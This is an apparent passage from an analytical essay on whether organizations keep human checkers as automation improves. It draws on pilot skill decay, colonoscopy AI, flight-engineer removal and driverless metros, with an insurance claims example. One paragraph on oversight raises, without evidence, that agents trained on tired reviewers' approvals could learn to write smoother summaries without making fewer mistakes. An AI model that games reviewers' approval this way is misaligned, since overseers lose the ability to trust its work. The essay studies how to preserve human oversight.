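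The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging the point at which they had to abandon the landing.

The researchers also disabled the warning system and gave the pilots false instrument readings. When one altimeter was wrong, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit worked. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

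The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and it didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that supervisors keep their skills by following what the automation does. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the result could also mean that weaker pilots are less attentive.

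If a similar pattern held at a claims desk, handlers could still operate the claims software but would be worse at working out why an unusual claim looks wrong, which is the skill they need for checking.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

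Skill decay may not explain the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. Since AI raised detection in randomized trials, the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

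In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| | Polish doctors | Norwegian doctors, experienced | Norwegian doctors, inexperienced |
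|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The trial could have missed a modest change, partly because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

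Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. So any decline may be temporary. This is encouraging for an organization that wants to bring people back, but a handler who supervises AI every day is still using it, as the Polish doctors were.

The Polish result also suggests that a human baseline measured after AI is introduced may be too low. Doctors did better before the clinics introduced AI than they did afterward, with or without it. Afterward, they did better with AI than without it. An organization that first measures its people after years of AI use could therefore conclude that the system outperforms them when it only outperforms people who are out of practice.

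### People who learn with AI from the start

The evidence for Bainbridge's worry about the next generation is stronger, because it includes randomized trials. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

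The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and they probably learned by fixing them. Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. They chose these approaches themselves, so existing differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. The session lasted about an hour, and the participants had less reason to learn the library than they would in a job.

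Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which need less human involvement than chat assistants, to reduce learning further. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this. People who used coding agents preferred them and did better at first than people who used chatbots, but they understood their own code much less and were no better at extending it later.

Brief use of AI can also affect skills people already have. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people practised fractions with or without AI and then solved three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier version of the experiment had shown a gap of 17 points, but its rules had excluded more weak participants from the group without AI. Most of the decline was among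 people who had asked the AI for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But the experiment involved only 15 minutes of low-stakes arithmetic, and the decline may reflect a drop in effort more than a loss of skill.

Reviewers may also be worse at checking work they didn't do themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, then looked for planted errors in both. They found 11% more errors, and worked 20% faster, in the code they had written alone. If this is true of reviewers generally, a handler who moves from settling claims to checking them may catch fewer errors even before their skills decay.

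### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. Ice had briefly blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. FlightGlobal reports that BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that the pilots had not applied the drill for unreliable airspeed readings. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, BEA described how failed attempts to understand the problem and a breakdown in teamwork made each other worse, ending in "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

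The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. AeroSafety World (2012) suggests the crew may have taken the stall warnings for false alarms or mistaken the shaking for a sign of flying too fast. They never tried to recover. The last recorded rate of descent was almost 11,000 feet a minute.

The Air France 447 crash matches Bainbridge's description of automation that works until something unusual happens, when people with little recent practice must take over. But it isn't clear that the pilots had lost a skill. BEA attributed their excessive control inputs to shock when the autopilot disconnected, made worse by a lack of training in the delicate handling that high altitude requires, so they may never have learned it properly. BEA also noted that the aircraft had no direct display of the angle at which the air met its wings, which would have helped them recognize the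 stall.

Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar failure, in which every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. All but one followed the false reading until a stall warning went off, and half triggered four or more warnings. But 14 lowered the nose at the first warning, and 15 eventually worked out what was wrong. Experienced pilots seem to commonly have difficulty with this failure but much less often fail to recover from it, at least in a simulator, where nobody is in danger.

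### From skill decay to removal

Skill decay could lead an organization to remove human supervisors even if the AI system stops improving. Reliable automation gives supervisors less practice, so they become worse at stepping in. Keeping them is then worth less, and the organization removes them. The evidence is weaker for each successive step.

Casner's study of pilots is good evidence that people practise less once a machine does the work. How much less depends on how the organization divides the work. Claims handlers who approve every claim get no practice settling claims themselves, while those who see only doubtful claims still practise on the hard ones. AI can also give people new things to practise. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers (Choudhuri 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*), 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. But the questions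 covered what AI let them do, so the survey was unlikely to reveal skills they had lost.

Less practice makes people worse at some of the skills they need to take over from automation, but not others. Pilots kept their hand-flying skills but struggled with navigation and diagnosis, and the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. The effect looks clearest for people who are still learning. None of these studies measured the share of errors the same reviewers caught over several years of AI use, which is the figure an insurer would need.

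If catch rates do fall, checking becomes less valuable, but perhaps not by much. Detection among the Polish doctors fell by about a fifth. If handlers' catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 63%, the break-even error rate at a desk where a check costs $2 and an error costs $500 would rise from 0.5% to 0.63%. Only an insurer whose system had an error rate between those two figures would have a new reason to drop the check. A large improvement in the system would affect that decision far more. Decay would matter more if it continued for years, or if new handlers never learned to settle claims.

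An insurer may also fail to notice the decline and keep paying for a check that is no longer worth the money.

Airlines provide the main evidence against the last step. Their pilots' skills weakened, but they kept the pilots, though in smaller crews. The industry responded with more practice. Casner and colleagues report that many airlines let pilots switch off automation to practise, and that US rules don't let pilots fly on instruments after six months of inactivity. That rule does little for pilots who fly every week with the autopilot on. After the Air France 447 crash, France's accident investigator, the BEA, recommended better simulators and more realistic exercises, according to Flying magazine.

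Airlines have reasons to keep human operators that insurers lack. A crash does so much damage that even a pilot who has lost some skill is worth paying for, and nobody can simply shut down an aircraft in flight. Casner (2014) argued that car drivers would be worse off than pilots, who have many layers of backup and, at altitude, more time to deal with a problem. Bainbridge thought the public might refuse high-risk systems with no person involved. Where errors do little damage and no regulator requires practice, an organization has less reason to retrain people and more reason to let them go.

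### Remedies and what they cost

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She admitted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of solving problems. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.

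Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Besides pauses and rotation, they recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI and record their own decision before seeing the agent's. They also want organizations to reward careful review instead of how much work people approve, and to choose reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

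Unaided work targets skill decay most directly, but it takes time. Suppose handlers settle one claim in twenty from scratch before looking at the system's answer, at $10 per claim instead of $2. The average check then costs $2.40, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, close to the 0.63% that results from letting the catch rate fall by a fifth. The insurer would therefore stop checking at nearly the same error rate either way, but at higher error rates the unaided work is worth its cost.

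Practice also has to resemble the failures people will meet. Training on puzzling readings didn't help Casner's pilots, and in the letter-search experiments, extra practice did little for targets of a different shape. An insurer that trains its handlers on last year's errors may prepare them poorly for a new model's errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. An insurer could reduce this risk by telling handlers afterwards which errors it had planted. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that the insurer tracks how long they spend on each claim may leave claims open longer without reading them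 more carefully. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

One objection to the whole programme is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents take actions a person must authorize, while search engines return results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Part of their evidence is people's own accounts of losing focus, which only weakly support a lasting decline. The Norwegian trial also suggests that some skills persist or return.

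Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on people's approval could make matters worse. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers who train on those approvals will get agents that write smoother summaries but don't make fewer mistakes. This seems plausible, but it is presented as a risk, without evidence that it has happened. The reply also doesn't settle whether people should keep practising a skill once a system is reliably better at it. Spending on practice is hard to justify if nobody will ever need the skill again, but it is hard to know that in advance.

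An employer can at least test which skills its people still have. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and linked them to two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and screening out those who used it as a substitute. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in what they can do without it, so an employer can't identify that difference by reviewing the work. An insurer could have its claims handlers settle claims without AI in a yearly test to check whether they could still take over. It would need to run the first test before introducing the system to learn how much the system has changed their skills.

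## How the flight engineer left the airliner cockpit

Airlines kept their pilots when automation weakened some of their skills, but they removed the flight engineer. According to the aviation site Key.Aero, widebody airliners carried at least a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer until the early 1980s. The flight engineer sat behind the pilots at a panel of gauges and switches and managed the engines and the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and cabin-pressure systems. The case is unusually well documented because a US presidential panel studied the accident record while airlines were still eliminating the job.

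### What replaced the engineer

The flight engineer's job began with repairs. In 1933 Pan American started carrying a mechanic on some aircraft to fix them in flight or at remote airfields. By 1947 airlines argued that domestic flights no longer needed an engineer for repairs or anything else. US regulators disagreed, and from 1948 they required a flight engineer on every new type of airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds at takeoff. In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight limit and instead began judging whether the proposed crew could handle the workload.

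Manufacturers then designed aircraft that two people could run. Douglas gave the DC-9 simpler systems and a central panel of warning lights that both pilots could see, and the FAA approved it for a two-person crew in 1965. Pilots could leave a system alone until its light came on, whereas an engineer had watched the gauges throughout the flight. On the DC-9-80, a later version approved in August 1980, two computers took over more of the flying, and either could do the work of both if the other failed. Boeing planned to go further with the 757 and 767, which would operate and monitor their own systems and show the systems' status on electronic displays.

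The unions objected that pilots would no longer see some of this information continuously. A pilot who sees only warnings depends on the machine to detect problems, as does a claims handler who sees only flagged claims.

### The same aircraft with two or three crew

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two people in 1967, but in the United States an airline's agreement with its pilots often decided how many actually flew it. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, describe a decade of disputes:

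| Airline | Crew on the 737 | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| United | Three | Arbitrators in 1970, for the length of the next union contract |
| Aloha | Two | An arbitrator in 1971, who cited light traffic and good weather |
| Frontier | Three, then two | A new contract in 1976 |
| Wien | Three, then two | An arbitrator in 1973, then a strike that ended in 1979 |
| Western | Three | Influenced by the United decision |

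United flew the 737 with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The aircraft was equally reliable at every airline, so reliability can't explain why Frontier removed the third person five years before United. Arbitrators did consider safety, and thought a third person would help at United during the 737's first years in service and was unnecessary on Aloha's easy routes. But Frontier removed the third person after a new contract and Wien after a strike, which is strong evidence that bargaining determined the timing.

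The dispute became national when the FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement to set up a presidential panel averted a pilots' walkout on 2 March 1981. President Reagan appointed John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, to chair it, with a NASA pilot and an Air Force general as the other members. The panel had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets.

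### The accident record

Both sides had statistics in their favour, but the results depended on which accidents and aircraft they counted. Boeing found that two-person crews were safer. ALPA objected that Boeing's three-crew group included widebodies, which had more accidents, but ALPA's own two-crew group included accident-prone turboprops. The FAA had also found a significantly lower accident rate with two-person crews. When the panel reapplied the FAA's own rules for excluding irrelevant accidents, it excluded another 50 accidents, and the rate for two-person crews was then slightly, but not significantly, higher than for three-person crews.

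The panel therefore started again with all 230 accidents to US passenger jets on scheduled flights from 1971 to 1980. It called 74 of them crew-related because official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
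| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews appear more than twice as safe in the first row, and the panel found the difference statistically significant, but most of it came from the Boeing 747, which always flew with three. A serious injury to one passenger counts as an accident, and most of the 747's accidents were injuries in turbulence, which an engineer can do little about.

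The last row shows the opposite. The rates imply that flights averaged about 55 minutes with two-person crews and an hour and 50 minutes with three. Most accidents happen near airports, so a longer flight adds hours without adding much risk, which makes three-person crews look safer per hour. For this reason, the panel preferred to count departures. If crew size made no difference, chance would produce an hourly gap in crew-related accidents this large about one time in twenty, which is borderline by the usual standard of statistical significance.

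Crew-related accidents per departure are the fairest of the four comparisons, and the rates for two-person and three-person crews differ little. McLucas and colleagues concluded that the safety records were "statistically indistinguishable", stressing that this rested on more than 14 years of experience, in which two-crew jets had made over 19 million departures. From this they inferred that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews.

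That inference goes further than the data, because 19 million departures were enough to rule out a large loss of safety but not a modest one. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents in 16 million two-crew departures and 51 in 29 million three-crew departures. With so few accidents, the true two-crew rate could plausibly have been from about half the three-crew rate to nearly 40% above it. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% increase, the panel would have needed about 250 million departures with each crew size, roughly a century of US airline traffic at the 1980 level.

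The 737 offered a better comparison because it flew with both two-person and three-person crews, but too few flew with three for the comparison to be conclusive. In five years of enforcement records, the panel found five crew-related violations on 737 flights with two-person crews and three on flights with three-person crews.

### The evidence for a third person

ALPA's best evidence came from a NASA system in which pilots and controllers voluntarily report hazards. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews, and they reported more problems with distractions. The panel found similar results when it checked, but gave them little weight because nobody had verified the reports and the crew size often had to be guessed. It also noted that accidents and violations showed no matching difference. This second reason is weak because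 accidents are so rare that a real difference could easily go undetected. Altitude errors are much more common, so a difference in them is easier to detect.

The panel also examined near-collisions reported by three-person crews in which someone saw the other aircraft in time to act. The third crew member saw it first in 37% of them, slightly more than the one-third expected if all three were equally good lookouts, despite having a poorer view. But these figures don't show how often the pilots alone would have seen the other aircraft too late. Actual collisions were too rare to show this either. Excluding those the crew could not have avoided, two-person crews had three collisions (0.220 per million departures) and three-person crews had five (0.207 per million).

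Other evidence suggested that the third person was a poor checker. Accident investigators had studied 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of which involved three-person crews. The third person had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of those 12. However, a study of accidents excludes flights on which a warning prevented one.

ALPA wanted the manufacturer to test two-person and three-person crews on the same flights in a simulator. The panel refused, because differences in training, experience and personality would probably hide any effect of crew size. The FAA had relied on flight tests in which crews flew realistic airline schedules for three days at a time, with simulated failures and pilots pretending to fall ill. Every evaluator thought two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely. ALPA pointed out that the pilots had made many errors even though the workload was never high.

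### No threshold for the machines

The panel did not set a reliability threshold for removing the flight engineer. Boeing expected the 757's electronic flight displays to average 1,500 hours between failures, compared with 1,200 for the older instruments on the 747. That was modest next to the automatic landing target of one accident in ten million landings. The FAA required backups for critical systems whatever the crew size, and the panel agreed that unreliable equipment should be improved rather than compensated for with a third crew member. The pilots had a more practical worry, that airlines would let aircraft take off with backups out of order, and the panel recommended testing combinations of such failures when approving future crew sizes.

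The standard for the crew itself was that the accident record should show no detectable loss of safety compared with a three-person crew. The panel could apply it only because part of the industry had already removed the engineer. By 1980, two-crew jets made 42% of scheduled passenger departures. An insurer could similarly drop the human check at some claims desks and compare them with the rest, but errors would be harder to detect than crashes because overpaid claims often go unnoticed.

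McLucas and colleagues published no cost figures, and they thought it a mistake to explain either side's position by money or jobs alone. But a rough calculation shows why the engineer was hard to justify on cost. Suppose a third crew member cost $100 per flight and the average crew-related accident cost $50 million (both numbers are invented). The third person would then have to prevent two accidents per million departures to cover that cost, more than the 1.46 crew-related accidents per million that two-person crews had. If an accident cost $100 million, the third person would have to prevent about two-thirds of those accidents.

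The panel concluded that the DC-9-80 was safe with two crew members and that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 could be too, subject to certification. This removed the safety argument for a third crew member, but airlines and unions still had to settle individual contracts. Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member on it, according to Key.Aero, but the plane ultimately flew with two. The number of two-crew jets worldwide rose from 39 in 1965 to 2,457 at the end of 1983, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989).

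### From two pilots to one

Airbus and Dassault have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone, possibly from 2027, according to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023), a repost of a Reuters story. Two pilots would still be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. On long flights, the second pilot could sleep during the cruise, so the airline might need fewer pilots on board.

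The flight engineer mostly ran machinery, and two people remained to notice mistakes after the job was removed. The second pilot checks the first and takes over if the first falls ill, so the proposal to remove the second pilot would eliminate that check for hours at a time.

EASA, the European regulator, commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in the resulting *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that safety equivalent to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on simulator experiments, a survey of pilots and earlier research.

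Their main concern was a pilot who becomes incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Cameras and other sensors can't yet detect this as accurately as a colleague can. Software that looks for strange control inputs would also be slow, because a pilot may go a long time during cruise without touching the controls. Such emergencies are rare. The 1981 panel counted ten incapacitations on two-crew flights in ten years, or about one per three million hours of pilot time. But if 1,000 flights a day each included five hours of solo cruise, that rate would produce one about every 19 months, and the only other pilot might be asleep.

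Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem immediately, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the simulator, most pilots found it hard to follow a procedure that made them wait before helping. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing useful consciousness. Rutten and colleagues doubted that a sleeping pilot could put one on in time.

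The experiments also showed why pilots check each other's decisions. One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. In another experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The solo pilot must also stay strapped in for the whole period, up to two and a half hours in the experiments. Healthy pilots need a toilet on average a little more than every two hours.

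These findings don't show that solo cruise would be less safe with the equipment the manufacturers intend to build. The manufacturers gave the researchers few details about it, and some of the experiments involved few people. One simulator experiment found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

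The burden of proof has also changed. In 1981, finding no detectable difference was enough to justify the smaller crew, whereas EASA now expects proponents to demonstrate equivalent safety. Regulators in 1981 could examine 19 million departures, but large airliners have no comparable record of solo flying. The financial case may also be weaker, since Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also extended pilots' permitted duty time.

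Pilots' unions object in principle to removing one of the two pilots, as well as to the current technology. ALPA argues that two pilots sitting side by side coordinate through nods and gestures as well as speech, and that each notices when the other's judgement declines. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told the UN's aviation agency that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for losing one. The unions have jobs to protect, but the independent study raises the same main safety concerns.

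A recent survey complicates their case. *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 76% of 7,200 pilots had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the previous month. Such lapses would be more dangerous with nobody else in the cockpit, but they also suggest that the second pilot is not always alert enough to check the first. The survey was done for a European pilots' association, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

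European rules still require two pilots on all jet airliners. After the study, EASA shifted its work to "smart cockpits" that monitor the crew's alertness and reduce its workload, and said this technology must first prove its benefit with two pilots on board. Such flights can show whether a monitor notices a drowsy pilot as quickly as a colleague does, but they provide much less evidence about how a pilot would cope alone.

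ALPA warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for solo flying continued. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation, whose member unions include cabin crew and air traffic controllers, joined the pilots' campaign against it. According to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, manufacturers are still proposing solo cruise, with support from some airlines. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety 2026* schedules a full revision of the agency's safety plan for around the end of the year, to apply from 2027.

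## Driverless metros and automatic telephone exchanges

Airliners still carry two pilots, but some city railways carry passengers with no staff on board. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from UITP, the international association of public transport, counts 60 cities with at least one fully automated metro line at the end of 2023, up from 13 in 2000. These lines made up 11% of the world's metro length. Telephone companies also replaced most of their switchboard operators with machines, but AT&T, the dominant American company, did not finish until almost 90 years after the automatic switch was invented. In both industries, organizations often kept people for decades after machines could do the work.

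### What moves from the driver to the system

Engineers grade train automation from 0 to 4. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the standard that assigns each function to staff or to the system.

| Grade | What the system takes over | What staff on the train still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight, like a tram driver in traffic |
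| 1 | Setting a safe route and keeping trains apart | Drive and do everything else |
| 2 | Keeping to a safe speed, accelerating and braking | Watch the track, work the doors, decide when to start, handle emergencies |
| 3 | Watching the track for people and obstacles | Handle emergencies and often work the doors |
| 4 | Everything else, with control-room staff helping in emergencies | Nothing |

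In *Automated Metros* (Klemenz and Norrenbrock, 2014), the system controls acceleration and braking from grade 2, while in the regulator's version of the standard, staff control them until grade 3.

At grade 2 the driver does little driving. On BART, the San Francisco area's metro, computers run trains at up to 80 mph and the operator is only a safety backup, according to Streetsblog California's *It's Time to Talk Again About Driverless Trains* (2023). The operator's main job is to watch for rare events, which people do badly.

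### Making the train's job easier

Engineers keep most hazards off the track, so an unattended train has less to deal with. Metros run on their own right of way, separate from other traffic, and many stations have platform doors that open only when a train is there.

STRMTG, France's safety agency for metros and trams, recorded 5,431 intrusions onto metro tracks in 2019 where platforms had no doors, and 24 where they did (STRMTG, 2020). In 2020 it recorded 4,340 and 24 (STRMTG, 2021). These are raw counts, but the number of lines can't explain the gap. Ten lines had platform doors in 2020, so at the same rate per line, France would have needed about 1,800 lines without doors to produce 4,340 intrusions, more than twice the 831 metro lines that existed worldwide in 2023.

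Platform doors also lengthen station stops, partly because staff or equipment must check that nobody is caught between the platform doors and the train doors. *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros*, a study from Imperial College London, still finds a net benefit, because fewer accidents also mean fewer delays. An insurer could build a rough equivalent of platform doors by accepting claims only through a fixed form that vets fill in, so that its system never had to read a photograph of a crumpled invoice.

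Signalling handles much of what remains by stopping trains when information is missing. Under the British guidance, an unattended train at a platform can't leave until the system receives confirmation that the doors have closed and locked, no alarm is active and nothing is in the gap or on the track ahead. A broken door sensor therefore causes a delay instead of an accident, and the delay makes the failure easy to notice. This safeguard doesn't help when a detector wrongly reports a clear track.

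Controllers handle the exceptions on an unattended metro, like claims handlers who see only flagged cases. When a passenger raises an alarm, the picture from the nearest camera appears on a controller's screen, and controllers can speak to passengers in every carriage. If the doors fail to close after a set number of tries, an authorized person must record the suspected cause and how it was resolved before the train moves. Unattended running must also stop when controllers know that someone is on the track.

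### The record of unattended lines

Evidence on how well driverless metro lines perform is limited, despite their spread. In *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015) collected data on 23 lines through questionnaires and interviews, and estimated that unattended operation could cut staff by 30% to 70%. Lines built for it cost more, but two metros estimated a return of 10% to 15% a year on the investment. Automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour, and the limited data available suggested that they were more reliable than lines with drivers. But automated lines tend to be newer, and their newer trains and track could explain the difference in reliability.

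Converting an old line gives a cleaner test of removing drivers because the tunnels and stations stay the same. Nuremberg has converted a line this way, as has Paris with its Line 1. *Automated metros*, by the industry association UITP, calls these conversions successful but gives no accident or punctuality figures for them. Even good figures would reflect any new doors and signals as well as the removal of drivers.

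A simple count of accidents would also be a poor measure of driving. Of the 1,276 events that STRMTG recorded for 2019, 1,191 involved falls, or people being struck or trapped by doors. Harsh braking may cause some of the falls inside trains, but most of these accidents probably depend more on platforms, doors and crowds than on who drives.

### At least as safe as before

French law requires new guided transport systems, and changes to existing ones, to be at least as safe overall as what already exists, a rule known as GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*). STRMTG quotes the rule from a 2003 decree, and STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how to show compliance with the current version, from 2017. The rule covers passengers, staff and third parties, so an operator can't ignore harm to outsiders, as a firm minimizing its own costs might.

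The British regulator likewise expects the whole system to be at least as safe as one with human drivers and controllers, but it sets stricter requirements for some parts. If removing drivers and adding platform doors prevented five serious injuries a year on a line, while slower evacuations caused one, the line would be safer overall and the French rule might allow the change. The British guidance requires an evacuation plan at least as effective as having staff on board, so the operator would have to improve evacuation first.

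The Office of Rail and Road also asks operators to replace the tasks drivers do without being assigned them, such as noticing damaged track or severe weather. A claims handler may similarly notice that one clinic's bills have suddenly doubled. An insurer that measured only the handler's catch rate on single claims would not count this contribution, and would lose it when it removed the handler.

Neither rule gives an error rate, and operators can hardly show compliance by counting serious accidents. STRMTG recorded no train collisions or derailments in 2019, then one collision and five derailments or similar events in 2020. With so few accidents, no operator could use a few years of data from a single line to show that it was as safe as before. Operators have to rely mostly on engineering analysis, as the makers of automatic landing systems did.

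### The open railway

Main-line railways are harder to seal off from their surroundings than metros. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes trials by the Dutch national railway between Hengelo and Enschede. The 8 km line has other traffic, three level crossings and a speed limit of 125 km/h. Between June and September 2025, a converted passenger train made 49 runs in unattended mode, covering 392 km without passengers. A safety driver stayed on board and had to take over several times, especially early on. The system later became stable enough to run for a full day, in daylight and mostly dry weather.

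The main limit was how far away the train's sensors could detect a person. In tests with the train standing still, its stereo cameras did so reliably at 50 metres, and a second set of sensors did so at 70 metres. The researchers assumed that the train takes one second to react and then brakes at 1.1 m/s². On those assumptions, it needs 50 metres to stop from 34 km/h and about 580 metres from 125 km/h. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h outside the stations and yards, but at that speed the 8 km would take 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes in the trials.

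A human driver travelling at 125 km/h who saw someone 300 metres ahead couldn't stop in time either. So "at least as safe as a driver" may be an easier standard to meet than always stopping in time, but using it requires knowing how often drivers prevent collisions.

The trials were also far too small to establish reliability. The researchers reported no missed obstacles in about ten low-speed runs towards a mannequin, but ten successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The same software could be reliable enough for a closed tunnel but not for a line with level crossings, so any judgment of its reliability must specify where it runs.

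### Why trains that could run alone still carry staff

London's Docklands Light Railway has been able to run trains without staff on board since it opened in 1987, according to the British regulator, but attendants still ride the trains and close the doors. Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation* reports that some metros with grade 4 lines also put attendants on every train, for example to help customers. UITP's figures for automated lines therefore overstate how many trains run without staff.

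Conversion costs explain why many older lines keep their drivers. Klemenz and Norrenbrock estimate that on a new line, the train control system costs about 5% more for grade 3 than for grade 2, and another 10% more for grade 4. An old line may also need new trains and rebuilt stations. London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* argues that full automation needs uniform trains and signalling and straight platforms, all of which London lacks. Some cities still consider conversion worthwhile, including Madrid, which is automating its Line 6, according to Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*.

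Evacuation is a safety reason to keep staff on board. Klemenz and Norrenbrock think staff do little for train reliability but could make passengers much safer in an emergency. If so, an attendant's value depends on rare events that have little to do with how well the train drives. After the worst accidents, though, staff may be unable to help, and passengers may have to get out by themselves.

Unions argue that drivers notice dangers that automatic systems miss. Railway Technology's *London Underground* quotes Mick Whelan, leader of the train drivers' union Aslef, describing a driver who saw a child's hand reaching up from the track when the automatic devices showed that the platform was clear. This shows that the devices could fail, but London Underground replied that a network designed for driverless trains would be different. One rescue also can't show whether drivers prevent more accidents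 than they cause.

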